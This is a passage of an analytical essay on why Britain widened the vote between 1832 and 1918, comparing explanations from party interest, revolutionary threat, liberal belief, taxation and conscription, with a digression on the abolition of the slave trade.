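Reformers also complained about favours in Parliament itself. In 1822 the Whig politician Lord John Russell compared members' votes on spending that he considered wasteful. Members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people had supported it by 19 to 1, while those for boroughs with more than 5,000 had opposed it by 66 to 47. Russell was arguing for reform and decided for himself what counted as waste, but the pattern matches the model's prediction. Voters' habits also changed after 1832. Lizzeri and Persico cite research showing that before then, a man who had voted Tory was almost as likely to vote Whig at the next election as to vote Tory again. Voters then became more loyal to a party, which may mean that fewer sold their votes to the highest bidder.

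Public spending moved in the expected direction. Local government spending rose from 17 percent of all government spending in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Poor relief fell from a peak of 2 percent of national output in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century.

The local share of spending rose partly because the national debt's share fell, from 39 percent in 1790 to 15 percent in 1890. Leaving the debt out, the local share still rose from about 28 to 48 percent. The timing is a bigger problem for the idea that the Act of 1832 turned politicians towards public goods. Social, economic and environmental services took 18 percent of public spending in 1790, no more than that in 1840, and 35 percent in 1890. The Act of 1867 fits the timing better, since towns asked for £11 million in subsidised loans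 for sanitary work between 1848 and 1870, and £84 million between 1871 and 1897.

Lizzeri and Persico think the fall in poor relief suggests that reform was not mainly about redistribution from rich to poor. While Parliament was widening the vote for itself and for town councils, it was narrowing control over relief. Laws of 1818–19 and 1834 gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each on the bodies that managed it. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model with only rich and poor, but better with the version in which the elite buys off the middle class, because the men who gained the vote in 1832 were more likely to pay for poor relief than to receive it. Lizzeri and Persico do not reject the threat of revolution as an explanation, and think that neither explanation is complete by itself.

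Towns offer a better test than national totals because the share of men who could vote in council elections varied widely between them. Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, followed 150 English and Welsh towns from 1867 to 1900. Spending on public goods was highest where about half of adult men could vote. Beyond that point it fell by up to about a quarter of the median town's spending. Spending also grew more slowly in towns where the national reforms of 1869 to 1878 added poor voters than in other towns.

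Chapman's explanation is that a household short of food may prefer lower taxes to better drains. Town councils could not legally provide education or welfare, so they had little else to offer a poor voter. The finding supports Lizzeri and Persico's account of the 1830s, when the vote spread from the rich to the middle class. It counts against their account of the later Acts, which reached much poorer men, but does not quite refute it. Members of Parliament in 1867 may have wrongly expected the new voters to want clean water.

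The same finding suggests another motive for reform. A rich man who disliked what the middle class was spending might want to give the poor the vote so they could help him stop it. Chapman thinks this could explain why some elites preferred creating a mass electorate to extending the vote gradually, and gives Disraeli's support for the 1867 Act as an example.

### Admitting the right voters

If politicians reasoned in this way, they cared about who joined the electorate at least as much as about its size. *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) builds a model on that idea. In the model, a conservative party represents landlords and a liberal party represents capitalists. The parties disagree about whether to levy taxes to pay for infrastructure and other support for industry. Landlords want no such spending, capitalists want some, and industrial workers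 want more because it raises their wages. Farm workers gain only indirectly and may side with the landlords. The party in office sets the minimum income a worker needs to vote. Both parties then offer what the median voter wants, so the party in office can change policy only by changing the electorate.

Suppose there are 20 landlords, 30 capitalists, 40 industrial workers and 110 farm workers, and only the landlords and capitalists can vote. The capitalists have a majority, but the landlords pull policy towards lower spending. A liberal government can offset the landlords' votes by admitting the 20 best-paid industrial workers, which puts the median capitalist in the middle of the electorate. It will then stop, because admitting more workers would push spending higher than most capitalists want.

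A conservative government gains nothing by slightly lowering the income limit for voting, because industrial workers earn more than farm workers and the change would admit only its opponents' allies. But if it gives everyone the vote, landlords and farm workers together have 130 votes out of 200. Conservatives should therefore want either a very narrow electorate or a very wide one. Llavador and Oxoby's main example is Bismarck, who gave German men the vote because he expected rural voters to outvote the liberals. Where landowners and businessmen had much the same interests, as in Spain and Italy, neither group had reason to look for allies among the poor.

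Llavador and Oxoby also object to Lizzeri and Persico's model on the grounds that if parties before reform had spent their favours on swing voters, those voters would have gained most from the old system, but the landed aristocracy did. This is a fair criticism of the model, though less so of the broader argument that a few people were profiting at the expense of other voters.

Their own model suggests one way supremacy could have encouraged reform. The industry that put Britain ahead of other states also enlarged the two groups that stood to gain from a wider vote, manufacturers and industrial workers. Industrial growth could therefore have contributed to both dominance and reform.

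The British parties do not match the model's parties well, though. Landowners led the Whigs as well as the Tories, so the ministry that carried the 1832 Act was hardly a party of capitalists. In 1867 a Conservative government did pass a wider extension than the Liberals had proposed the year before, as the model predicts. But it admitted townsmen and left out most farm workers, who were the landlords' natural allies in the model. A Liberal government gave farm workers the vote in 1884, although in the model a party of capitalists would want to keep them out. The explanation fits 1884 if it is reduced to the claim that parties admit the people they expect to vote for them, and if the Liberals thought that farm workers would vote against their landlords. It then depends on what politicians expected, which cannot be derived from the model.

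Those expectations could easily be wrong. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that party advantage cannot explain the 1867 Act, because it added most of its voters in the boroughs, where the Liberals were strong, and the Conservatives lost the 1868 election. Berlinski and Dewan (2010), in *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote*, tested whether the new voters caused that defeat by comparing boroughs that had kept the same boundaries and number of seats since the 1865 election. The Liberals did no better, in votes or in seats, where the electorate had grown more. This weakens Acemoglu and Robinson's objection, since the Act does not seem to have caused the Conservatives' defeat. It also weakens the view that Liberals wanted reform because poorer voters would favour them, since there is no sign that the new voters favoured them more than the old ones did in 1868.

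### How members voted on the franchise

Basu and colleagues used 300 House of Commons votes on the franchise, held between 1830 and 1918, to estimate what share of men each member would ideally have let vote. In July 1839, for example, members voted on a petition for universal male suffrage from the Chartists, a mass working-class movement. Granting it would have raised the share of men who could vote from 19.4 percent to about 99 percent. Basu and colleagues assume that each member voted for whichever figure was closer to his own preference. On that assumption, members who supported the petition wanted more than about 59 percent of men to have the vote, and those who opposed it wanted less. Combining many such votes narrows the range for each member.

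From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals wanted a franchise more than 50 percentage points wider than Conservatives did, after allowing for differences between their constituencies. In the 1850s, the median Liberal wanted over 60 percent of men to have the vote, and by 1884 about 80 percent. Conservative views hardly changed for most of the century.

Basu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to electoral interest. They reason that the new voters would be poorer than the old ones and so closer to the Liberals, and that Conservatives could not change their policies fast enough to win them over. But Liberals may also have wanted more men to vote because they thought it right, and members would have voted the same way for either reason.

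The effect of inequality is better evidence that interests mattered. Basu and colleagues expected that where earnings were very unequal, poor voters would demand higher taxes on the rich, making it harder for a member to satisfy both his old voters and his new ones. They estimated inequality in each constituency in England and Wales from the occupations recorded in the census and typical earnings in each occupation. Members for highly unequal constituencies wanted a narrower franchise than members for relatively equal ones. The difference was 9 percentage points among Liberals and 13 among Conservatives after allowing for influences common to each Parliament, and 18 and 21 points without that adjustment. Earnings grew more equal from the middle of the century, which could help explain why resistance to reform weakened.

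It explains some reforms better than others. The census figures begin in 1851, so they are little help in explaining the Act of 1832. Among Conservatives the effect was strong only after 1868, so it does not explain why a Conservative government passed the 1867 Act. The method also gives each member one fixed preference for his whole career, so it would miss any change of mind between the bills of 1866 and 1867. Members for farming constituencies were not consistently more hostile to reform than others, although Llavador and Oxoby's division between landlords and capitalists suggests they should have been.

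Basu and colleagues fit these results into a general rule that politicians extend the vote when they stand to lose less by admitting people than by excluding them. If new voters are admitted, members and their existing voters expect to lose seats and pay higher taxes. The losses from exclusion include the burden of repression, and they grow when people without the vote become better organised or the state becomes less able to keep them out. Either a fall in the expected losses from admission or a rise in those from exclusion can therefore lead to reform.

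The rule allows for both fear and party interest, and it explains why two politicians who saw the same crowds could disagree about reform. Dependence matters because excluding people does a government more harm when it needs their labour or obedience and they can withhold it. But a Liberal who expected to gain seats stood to benefit from admitting new voters, so he had reason to support reform even if excluding them did no harm.

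The two costs are hard to measure separately because economic growth affected both, changing the distribution of income and people's ability to organise. Basu and colleagues could isolate the cost of exclusion only by using the votes of 1917, during the First World War. Their evidence on the Reform Acts is almost entirely about the cost of admission. Without a separate measure of the cost of exclusion, the rule can fit any outcome, because anyone can say after a reform that this cost must have become too high.

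### The Parliament that already existed

These explanations all assume an elected Parliament in which politicians compete. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, parties keep their promises and the party with more votes carries out its policy. Basu and colleagues assume that Parliament decides the size of the electorate by majority vote. In Llavador and Oxoby's model, the government can change which workers vote but cannot take the vote from the rival part of the elite. They acknowledge that without this restriction a landlords' party might disenfranchise the capitalists and get its way by a coup.

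This matters because the claim about supremacy concerns whether a government without foreign rivals would end such competition. The models assume it would not, so they can explain why a competitive Parliament might admit more voters, but not why a powerful government would keep tolerating that competition.

Britain only partly fitted the assumption. According to Berlinski and Dewan, many seats had no contest before 1867, because one party stood unopposed or the two parties had agreed to share them. Contests became more common after the Act, especially where it added the most voters. Moser and Reeves find in *Taking the leap* that party was the strongest influence on how members voted on reform in these years, but that it does not fully explain their votes because modern party institutions did not yet exist. A model that treats each party as a single actor with one aim therefore describes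 the Commons only roughly in 1867, and even less accurately in 1832.

Even full competition would not guarantee a wider vote. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (Lageschulte and Nishimura, 2026) proves that when politics involves two or more separate issues, in some electorates a majority would gain by voting to exclude some of the other voters. The reformed Parliament did something similar in 1834, when it gave the wealthy extra votes on poor relief.

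But British politicians did compete for office, and neither side could keep the other out for good. In Spain, the two main parties agreed to take turns in government and fixed the elections accordingly. Llavador and Oxoby say that this delayed the extension of the vote, but Spain gave all adult men the vote in 1890, and ministers went on fixing the results. When parties have agreed in advance who will win, politicians have little to gain from new voters, and those voters gain little influence over the government.

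## Liberal belief as the explanation

Liberals in the House of Commons wanted a much wider franchise than Conservatives did. Party interest is one possible reason, but they may also have believed their own argument that many men without a vote were fit to have one and that excluding them was unjust. If enough members believed this, Parliament could have widened the vote without facing a threat or expecting a gain.

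### Mill's theory of the franchise

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that nearly every adult should have a vote, partly because voting educates people. In Mill's view, a labourer does routine work and meets few new ideas. Political discussion teaches him that distant events affect his own life, and acting with others makes him feel part of a larger community. But politicians address their arguments to voters, and Mill compares everyone else to the audience in a courtroom, who hear the case while the lawyers speak to the jury. His evidence was the United States, where travellers found ordinary people unusually well informed, which Alexis de Tocqueville had traced to democratic institutions. But Mill also says that the northern states were probably the only place where everyone could learn some history and geography, so schools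 may deserve part of the credit he gives to the vote.

He also thought exclusion unjust in itself. A state that can compel a man to pay taxes, fight and obey its laws owes him a say in how it uses that power. Rulers must consider voters' wishes but can choose whether to consider anyone else's, and even well-meaning rulers are usually too busy to do so.

On this argument, the government owes a man a vote because it has power over him. It would owe him one even if it could do without his money and service. This is a view about what rulers ought to do, and it gives no reason to expect that they would do it.

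Mill did not apply this argument to everyone. He would have refused the vote to anyone who could not copy out an English sentence and do a simple sum in front of the registrar. He wanted only taxpayers to elect the assembly that voted taxes, and suggested a small tax on every adult so that the poorest could qualify. He would also have denied the vote to anyone who had received parish relief, the local support for the poor, in the previous five years or so. This rule fits badly with his argument from justice, because a pauper has to obey the law like everyone else. Mill answered that a man who lives on other people's money gives up his claim to equal rights with them, so in this case he did make the vote depend on what a person contributes.

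Mill also did not think that all votes should count equally. He feared that manual labourers, who would be the majority under universal suffrage, would pass laws in the interest of their own class. He therefore proposed extra votes for people whose work suggested more education or judgment, such as foremen, merchants, members of the professions and university graduates. Wealth alone would not count, and a poor man could earn extra votes by passing an examination. Mill did not want the educated to have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. He thought that universal suffrage without some such scheme risked doing more harm than good, but none of the three Reform Acts adopted his proposal.

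Mill distrusted complete power in anyone's hands. People who are "supreme over everything", he wrote, "have no longer need of the arms of reason". He thought the best position for any class was to be strong enough to make a good argument succeed but too weak to override one. Mill was writing about classes within a country, but he gives a reason for the claim about supremacy that does not depend on foreign rivals. On his account, rulers stop listening when nobody at home can resist them, and a lead over other navies would matter only if it helped put them in that position.

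### Gladstone's statement of 1864

On 11 May 1864 the Commons debated a bill from a Liberal member, Edward Baines, to lower the borough voting qualification from £10 to £6. The bill had a negligible chance of passing, as McGowan (2021) notes, but there were rumours that William Gladstone, the chancellor of the exchequer, would say something startling. According to Hansard, Gladstone said that working men made up less than a tenth of voters and that fewer than one working man in fifty had a vote. He argued that members who wanted to exclude the other forty-nine should have to show why.

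He then declared that every man was "morally entitled to come within the pale of the Constitution" unless "personal unfitness" or "political danger" disqualified him. In the next sentence he ruled out "sudden, or violent, or excessive" change, and he applied the principle only to a select part of the working class.

The exceptions to Gladstone's principle were wide enough that an opponent of reform could have accepted it and replied that most working men were unfit or dangerous. But it mattered more that he had shifted the burden of proof and offered evidence that working men were fit to vote. Lancashire's cotton workers had been patient and orderly through the terrible winter of 1862, when the American Civil War had cut off their cotton. Working men in Rochdale and other northern towns were running successful co-operative shops. The day before he spoke, the engineers' union had asked him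 to let it put its funds in the government's savings banks.

The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that Gladstone had "exploded a mine" among the Liberals, though he had not committed himself to the £6 figure. The next speaker said that the speech led directly to universal suffrage. But Gladstone had named a limit. He was content for working men to make up a third of the voters in towns, but thought that giving them two-thirds would provide some grounds for fearing class rule. The minutes in Hansard's *House Of Commons* show that the House rejected the bill that day. Three years later, Parliament made working men a majority of the voters in towns. The belief Gladstone expressed in 1864 does not explain the Reform Act that passed, though it might explain a more moderate one.

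### The test of capacity

Both men were applying what the historian Alan Kahan calls the discourse of capacity. Pedersen (2004), reviewing Kahan's book on European liberalism, explains that democrats argued about universal rights and conservatives about historical or hereditary ones, while liberals asked who had the capacity to vote. By capacity they meant roughly the independence and judgment to use a vote well.

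Liberals understood capacity in two ways. Some wanted Parliament to contain a balance of the country's classes and interests, and usually accepted property as the qualification. Others judged people individually and wanted to give the vote to anyone with enough education and ability. The first group might accept a prosperous shopkeeper who could barely read, and the second a poor schoolmaster. Kahan (2003), in *Liberalism and Suffrage, 1830–47*, observes that liberals disagreed from the beginning about who had capacity, and that their differences grew over the century.

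The test of capacity could therefore justify giving a man the vote or refusing it, depending on what counted as evidence. In 1832 a £10 house counted as evidence of independence. By 1864 Gladstone was using the same test against the £10 rule. He asked whether the best-off workers, whom the rule mostly excluded, were really inferior to the poorest of the middle class, whom it admitted. At Newark, one of the boroughs where poorer men had voted by old custom, the rule had cut the electorate from nearly 1,600 in December 1832, when Gladstone first won the seat, to little more than 700 in 1864. Robert Lowe, another Liberal, would soon use the test to oppose reform altogether.

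Some people, most clearly educated women with property, passed any version of the test and still had no vote. Mill thought women should vote, but most liberals meant men when they spoke of universal suffrage.

According to Kahan, liberals began to speak of an individual's right to vote instead of his capacity for it during the debates on the 1884 Act. This makes belief a better explanation of the 1884 Act than of the 1867 Act. An MP who thought in terms of rights no longer needed proof that each farm labourer was fit to vote, and had little reason to treat him differently from a town labourer.

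### Telling belief from interest

A politician who only wanted seats could have made the same speeches as one who believed in reform. Gladstone's speech contains support for each of the rival explanations. He said that working men with votes usually followed their landlords and employers, which would have reassured anyone worried about losing influence. He warned that resentment at exclusion might unite working men against the other classes. He also thought that a wise government should prevent agitation by acting before it began, which closely fits the threat-of-revolution theory. But he was arguing for reform when, as he admitted, working men were not agitating for it.

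The motives are also hard to separate with statistics. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, boroughs that had governed themselves in medieval times were significantly more likely to support the 1832 Act. A tradition of political thought may have survived in those towns, but they may equally have kept merchants with common interests, or institutions that made organising easier.

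Conviction is easier to identify when people act against their own interests. Franchise reform has few clear examples of this, because nearly every reformer could hope to gain something. Britain's campaign against the slave trade, which the same Parliament carried out over much of the same period, is a better example.

### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805 British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the colonies. Until 1867 British governments also bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them give up the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that this effort cost Britain about 1.8 percent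 of its national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. They know of no more expensive moral effort by a modern state on behalf of foreigners.

The costs listed separately add up to 1.95 percent, more than the published total, which leaves out lost exports to West Africa. About three-quarters of that sum is trade Britain might otherwise have had, so the estimate depends on guesses about how that trade would have grown. The patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent. Even so, people at the time could see that they were paying. Compensation to slave owners came to £20 million, about 5 percent of a year's national output, and higher sugar prices cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846.

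Not everyone accepts that the motive was moral. Walvin's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026) reports a general consensus in this century that the reasons were economic, a view that goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Kaufmann and Pape reply that the sugar colonies were not in decline. Production reached a record in 1805, and Britain's share of it was rising.

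*Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan 2024) offers a different economic explanation for the vote of 1833. Revolts lowered the value of slaves, which made compensation more attractive to their owners. Across 192 boroughs, MPs were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. Leon-Ablan calculates that the revolts accounted for 37 to 43 votes. This may well explain part of the majority, but not why Britain went on pursuing foreign slave ships for another thirty years, when there was no compensation to collect.

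Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign against slavery mainly to Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and they saw the planters as allies of the aristocracy and clergy who held power over them at home. In the early years, only about thirty members of the Commons were firmly committed to ending slavery. The 1832 Act then gave many Dissenters the vote. They made up about 21 percent of the new electorate and often held the balance between the parties, and the next election returned between 140 and 200 members who had pledged to support emancipation. Many politicians who cared little about slavery themselves now had an electoral interest in voting against it, because Dissenting voters were committed to ending it.

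Once the patrols came under attack, belief seems to have mattered inside Parliament too. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology was the dominant influence on how members voted on ending them. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols took up more than 14 percent of the navy's ships. But the vote of March 1850 is hard to read as a test of belief. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained that the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had forced members to treat it as a vote of confidence in his government, so a member could have supported the patrols just to keep it in office. Gladstone, who sympathised with the cause, argued for ending the patrols because he thought they had failed.

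Parliament also acted against antislavery conviction at least once. In 1846 it ended the tax advantage for sugar from the British colonies, where workers were now free. Consumers got cheaper sugar, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply.

So Parliament was sometimes willing to act on moral belief at considerable expense, and a theory that explains members' decisions only by fear and self-interest is incomplete. But that expense was mostly money, whereas widening the franchise required members and existing voters to share power. A man might accept higher sugar prices on principle and still not want his labourers to be able to outvote him.

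Between 1793 and 1805, war with revolutionary France made conservatives treat almost any reform as a step towards revolution, and Parliament repeatedly rejected abolition of the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade only after the danger of revolution had receded and the navy had destroyed French and Spanish sea power at Trafalgar. Safety from foreign enemies seems to have made reform easier, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about supremacy.

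### An old belief and sudden reforms

Liberal belief cannot explain why the Reform Acts came in 1832 and 1867 and not in between, because it was present throughout. Whigs had been proposing reform since the 1780s, decades before the first Reform Act. Between 1848 and 1865, by Kahan's count, British liberals considered widening the suffrage in ten debates and never agreed on how to do it. Gladstone called Parliament's record on the question since 1851 "most unsatisfactory".

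A defender could answer that the facts had changed, so someone applying the same test of fitness in 1817 and 1864 could honestly have reached different answers. In 1817 a London crowd attacked the Prince Regent's carriage, and the government responded with spies and imprisonment without trial. Gladstone contrasted this with the trust working men showed in Parliament by 1864. This argument accounts for a change of opinion over half a century. But if opinion shifted gradually, the vote should have widened gradually too, and the share of men who could vote hardly changed between the first two Acts.

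A more convincing explanation is that pressure forces a government to respond and belief influences how it responds. A frightened government could make concessions or use force. A minister who thought men without the vote were capable of using it had a reason to choose concessions. Belief could also decide which men got the vote. The Act of 1832 stopped at men with £10 houses, which fits the idea that the vote should depend on capacity, although a politician trying to placate the middle class would have drawn a similar line.

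Kahan's comparison with France shows that the breadth of the franchise depended heavily on circumstances as well as liberal belief. Liberals in both countries were reacting to the French revolution of 1830, and they argued about capacity in similar terms. But the French law of 1831 gave the vote to only 2 or 3 percent of men, a small fraction of the British share. Kahan argues that British liberals accepted a wider franchise because they felt more secure. They dominated Parliament, and even conservative landowners accepted constitutional monarchy. French liberals faced a hostile aristocracy, republicans who wanted far more, and a Paris population used to revolution.

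## The vote in exchange for taxes and military service

Liberals who wanted men of property to vote were concerned about the power of the Crown as well as that of the crowd. A man with his own house and income was hard for a king or a great landowner to control, and taxpayers could trust a Parliament elected by such men with more of their money. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) base their explanation of the 1832 Act on this idea in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*.

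Their explanation is one of several in which a government trades votes for resources it cannot easily take. Cox and colleagues compare the vote to a share in a company. Investors would not invest without voting rights, because they would have no way to stop the managers from wasting their money. A government that wants more tax, or soldiers who fight hard, may likewise have to give taxpayers and soldiers some control over how it uses their money and service. This is the most direct form of the claim about dependence. It differs from the threat-of-revolution theory because people can bargain by withholding money or effort, even when there is no prospect of an uprising.

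### Taxpayers and the police

England had almost no professional police before 1829. A French visitor reported in 1737 that the English would rather be robbed by desperate men than by ministers. Landowners kept order with volunteer cavalry and paid into private associations that prosecuted thieves. They put up with riots and the expense because they feared what a king might do with a paid force.

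They had some reason to worry. Since 1689 Parliament had controlled the military budget year by year, but it gave each monarch a grant for life, the Civil List, to run the civil side of government. Monarchs could spend this money as they liked, and they used some of it to buy the loyalty of members of Parliament with pensions and well-paid posts.

Whig governments dealt with this in three steps. The Civil List Act of 1831 put all civil spending under Parliament's control. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the seats that the king's allies in the Lords had controlled, and gave the vote to men with enough property to resist pressure. It also took the vote from poor men who lived outside the boroughs where they voted, because reformers thought landowners controlled these voters. The electorate shrank in a third of the surviving boroughs. The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 gave elected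 town councils control of their budgets and required every borough to set up a police force.

The towns spent heavily on the new police. In 81 boroughs that set up forces in 1836, policing took an average of 23 percent of the town's spending the following year. If other spending had stayed the same since 1835, the police raised the towns' total spending by about 30 percent. The new forces partly replaced older ones such as the volunteer cavalry, but Cox and colleagues calculate that, even after subtracting the savings from this, total spending on keeping order rose by £58,768 between 1835 and 1838.

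Cox and colleagues compared 119 towns that had no police before 1836 and found that those near the Swing riots spent the most on policing. Police spending rose from nothing to about 6 pence a head in towns where the authorities had caught no rioters within ten kilometres, and to about 8 pence, roughly 35 percent more, where they had caught at least one. The difference is only weakly statistically significant, but it is larger and more reliable for towns where more than seven rioters were caught nearby.

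This suggests another reading of Aidt and Franck's finding that places near the riots elected more reformers. Voters there may have wanted better protection from the rioters rather than a concession to them. Cox and colleagues find some support for this in the vote on the Civil List that brought down Wellington in November 1830. Members for counties with more riots were more likely to vote against him, yet Sir Edward Knatchbull, who led the Tory rebels, opposed parliamentary reform. County members who had seen more riots were no more likely than others to mention disorder when they debated reform.

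If this account is right, the government gave votes to one group and used that group's taxes to police another, so the wider vote strengthened repression. Later versions of the threat-of-revolution theory treat repression as an alternative to reform. But a government that widens the vote to raise taxes can also gain power over the people still excluded. The farm labourers who had broken threshing machines in 1830 faced new police in the nearby towns within about six years, but waited more than fifty for the vote.

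London's police are a problem for the theory because Parliament created them in 1829, three years before the Reform Act. Parliament calmed the old fears by having a separate official handle the money and submit his accounts to it every year. Taxpayers evidently cared about control of the budget, as the theory requires, but Parliament provided it without changing who could vote. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that politicians hardly discussed police reform in the election of 1831. And many of those whose objections had kept professional police out of England were gentry, who could already vote.

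Evidence from abroad is inconclusive. Five other countries that adopted lasting liberal constitutions between 1814 and 1848 reorganised their police soon afterwards, but continental states had long had police forces and did not need a wider vote to create them. Cox and colleagues explain well what the reformed British state was able to do, but explain less convincingly why the Whigs reformed it.

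### Votes for soldiers

A government can force a man into the army, but making him fight well is harder. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, ask what a rich elite would have to offer its conscripts. In their model, each soldier either fights hard or shirks. The state catches only some shirkers, and those it catches lose all future benefits. A soldier therefore fights hard only if the benefits are large enough and he expects them to last.

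Suppose the state catches half of all shirkers, and a soldier values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now. Benefits of 2 a year for ever, starting next year, are worth 18 to him today. By shirking he would lose half of that on average, so he will fight if the burden of effort and danger is less than 9. If he expects the government to end the benefits after one year, they are worth only 1.8, and he would lose an average of 0.9 by shirking.

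The elite thus has the same commitment problem as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, except that the threat is a foreign enemy instead of an uprising. Once peace looks secure, the elite has less reason to pay, and giving the poor the vote solves the problem in the same way.

Whether the elite will go that far depends on what it would lose in a defeat. Suppose the rich have an income of 100 a year, and soldiers will fight only if the rich give up 20 of it every year, either by keeping a promise or by living under a democracy. Keeping the bargain leaves the rich with 80 a year, which is worth 800 in all. If they break it, they keep the full 100 until the next war. Their soldiers will not fight in that war, so they lose it, and afterwards they lose a share L of their income for good. Say that the chance of war in the next year is 50 percent when a war has just ended and 5 percent once peace has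 settled. Breaking the bargain just after a war is then worth

1,000 − 531L,

and breaking it in settled peace is worth

1,000 − 279L.

The rich will keep a promise to grant the vote after a war if L, their loss from defeat, is above about 0.38. They have to keep this promise only once, because in the model they cannot take the vote back. They could break a promise of money at any time during a long peace, so they will keep it only if L is above about 0.72. The rich therefore offer their soldiers nothing if they would lose little from defeat, and the soldiers can believe a promise of money if the rich would lose nearly everything. The rich have to share power only when L lies between these two levels.

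Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany, with dangerous neighbours on several sides, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy, while Britain, protected by the sea, gave its people the vote. They place twentieth-century Latin America and Africa at the other extreme, where states fought few large wars and elites conceded little. But nobody has measured L for any of these countries. By 1914 Britain depended on imported food, so losing command of the sea could have been as disastrous for it as an invasion for Germany.

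Ticchi and Vindigni limit their theory to mass armies of conscripts. Conscripts cannot hold out for better pay as volunteers can, so the government has more reason to compensate them in some other way. The theory therefore cannot explain the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884, which Britain passed when its army and navy were made up of volunteers. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute those Acts to fear of revolution and conflict within the elite.

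The model also makes the claim about supremacy more precise, since it implies that a state with little to fear from abroad will concede nothing to its soldiers. In 1867 Britain was about as safe from foreign attack as a large state could be, yet Parliament nearly doubled the electorate. Parliament clearly had reasons to widen the vote other than military need, though military need may be one reason to do so.

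Governments that did conscript were more likely to widen the vote, though only in wartime. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) studied countries that had not yet given all men the vote, from the early nineteenth century onwards. Without conscription, a country's chance of extending the vote to more men in a given year was about 1.5 percent, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. The data include only 47 extensions, so the wartime figure probably depends on a few cases.

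Ingesson and colleagues considered two reasons why conscription might lead governments to extend the vote. Governments might think it unjust to make men risk their lives without a vote, or they might fear what armed men will do when they come home. If fear were the reason, conscription should also have led to other democratic reforms, especially just after a war, but it did not. Nor did it make governments more likely to pass reforms that gave votes only to women, whom states rarely conscripted. Both results favour the idea that governments gave men the vote in exchange for military service.

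Individual countries are harder to classify. Ingesson and colleagues cite Bismarck's grant of the vote to all German men in 1871 as an example of conscription widening the franchise. Ticchi and Vindigni discount the same reform because Prussia's elite kept the real power, and they use Germany to show how a government could motivate conscripts without democracy.

### Conscription and the Act of 1918

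Britain relied on volunteers at the start of the First World War, but too few came forward. In January 1916 Parliament conscripted unmarried men aged 18 to 41, and in May it added married men. That October the government set up a cross-party conference on electoral reform under the Speaker of the House of Commons, James Lowther. In January 1917 the conference recommended giving the vote to all men and some women.

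The war had made the existing rules unworkable. UK Parliament's *Women get the vote* explains that voters had to have been resident for the twelve months before an election, so large numbers of men serving overseas would have been unable to vote, including some who had been entitled to vote before the war. According to *British Representation of the People Act*, a note published in 1918, such difficulties soon convinced the conference that it could no longer tie the vote to property.

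Parliament could have solved the practical problem with a much smaller change. One section of the *Representation of the People Act* (1918) let servicemen register wherever they would have qualified if they had not been serving. That rule alone would have restored the vote to men who had it before the war, but soldiers who had never qualified would still have had no vote. Parliament instead gave the vote to men over 21 who had lived in an area for six months, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war.

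The Act also gave the vote to women over 30 who met a modest property qualification or whose husbands did. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act 1918* puts the electorate at 7.7 million before the Act and 21.4 million after it. The Act added more than ten times as many voters as the 1867 reform did, when Britain had lost its industrial lead and was fighting for its survival.

Parliament came closest to treating the vote as a reward for service when it took the vote away from men who had refused to serve. Conscientious objectors lost it for the rest of the war and five years afterwards, unless they could show that they had done other work of national importance. The government had proposed seven years, according to *No Vote for Five Years After the War* (1917), a news report in the Dominion. The same section of the Act that disqualified objectors ended the rule that had disqualified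 men who received poor relief.

The Commons debated this penalty in November 1917. Hansard records Andrew Bonar Law, the chancellor of the exchequer, defending the state's right "to demand that every citizen shall give his life" in its service. Lord Hugh Cecil, a Conservative, objected that Parliament had offered these men an exemption and was now punishing them for accepting it. He also pointed out that Parliament had not extended conscription to Ireland, yet the bill would give the vote to young Irishmen who had not served.

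Cecil's second objection is a problem for any theory that treats the Act as a simple exchange. Parliament did not match votes to service among women either. A woman of 25 who had spent the war making shells got no vote, while a householder's wife of 50 could vote even if she had done no war work. In UK Parliament's *The Representation of the People Act 1918*, the Speaker says the age limit was meant to make the number of women voters roughly equal to the number of men. The theory could still hold for men in Britain if governments bargain with whole classes, since nobody could measure each person's contribution, but that does not explain the treatment of young women or of Ireland.

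### How members changed their votes

The war did change how members of Parliament voted. Basu and colleagues used each member's votes over his whole career to estimate how wide a franchise he wanted. These estimates explained almost 80 percent of the variation in votes in the last major franchise division before the war, which the study dates to June 1914. They explained about 60 percent in March 1917 and only half in June 1917.

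Most of the change was among Conservatives. Basu and colleagues looked at English and Welsh Conservatives who had not supported a bill for universal male suffrage in a 1909 Commons vote. In 1917, most of them backed universal male suffrage or something close to it, at about the same rate as Conservatives first elected after 1910. The change therefore came mainly from members who changed their position, rather than from new members.

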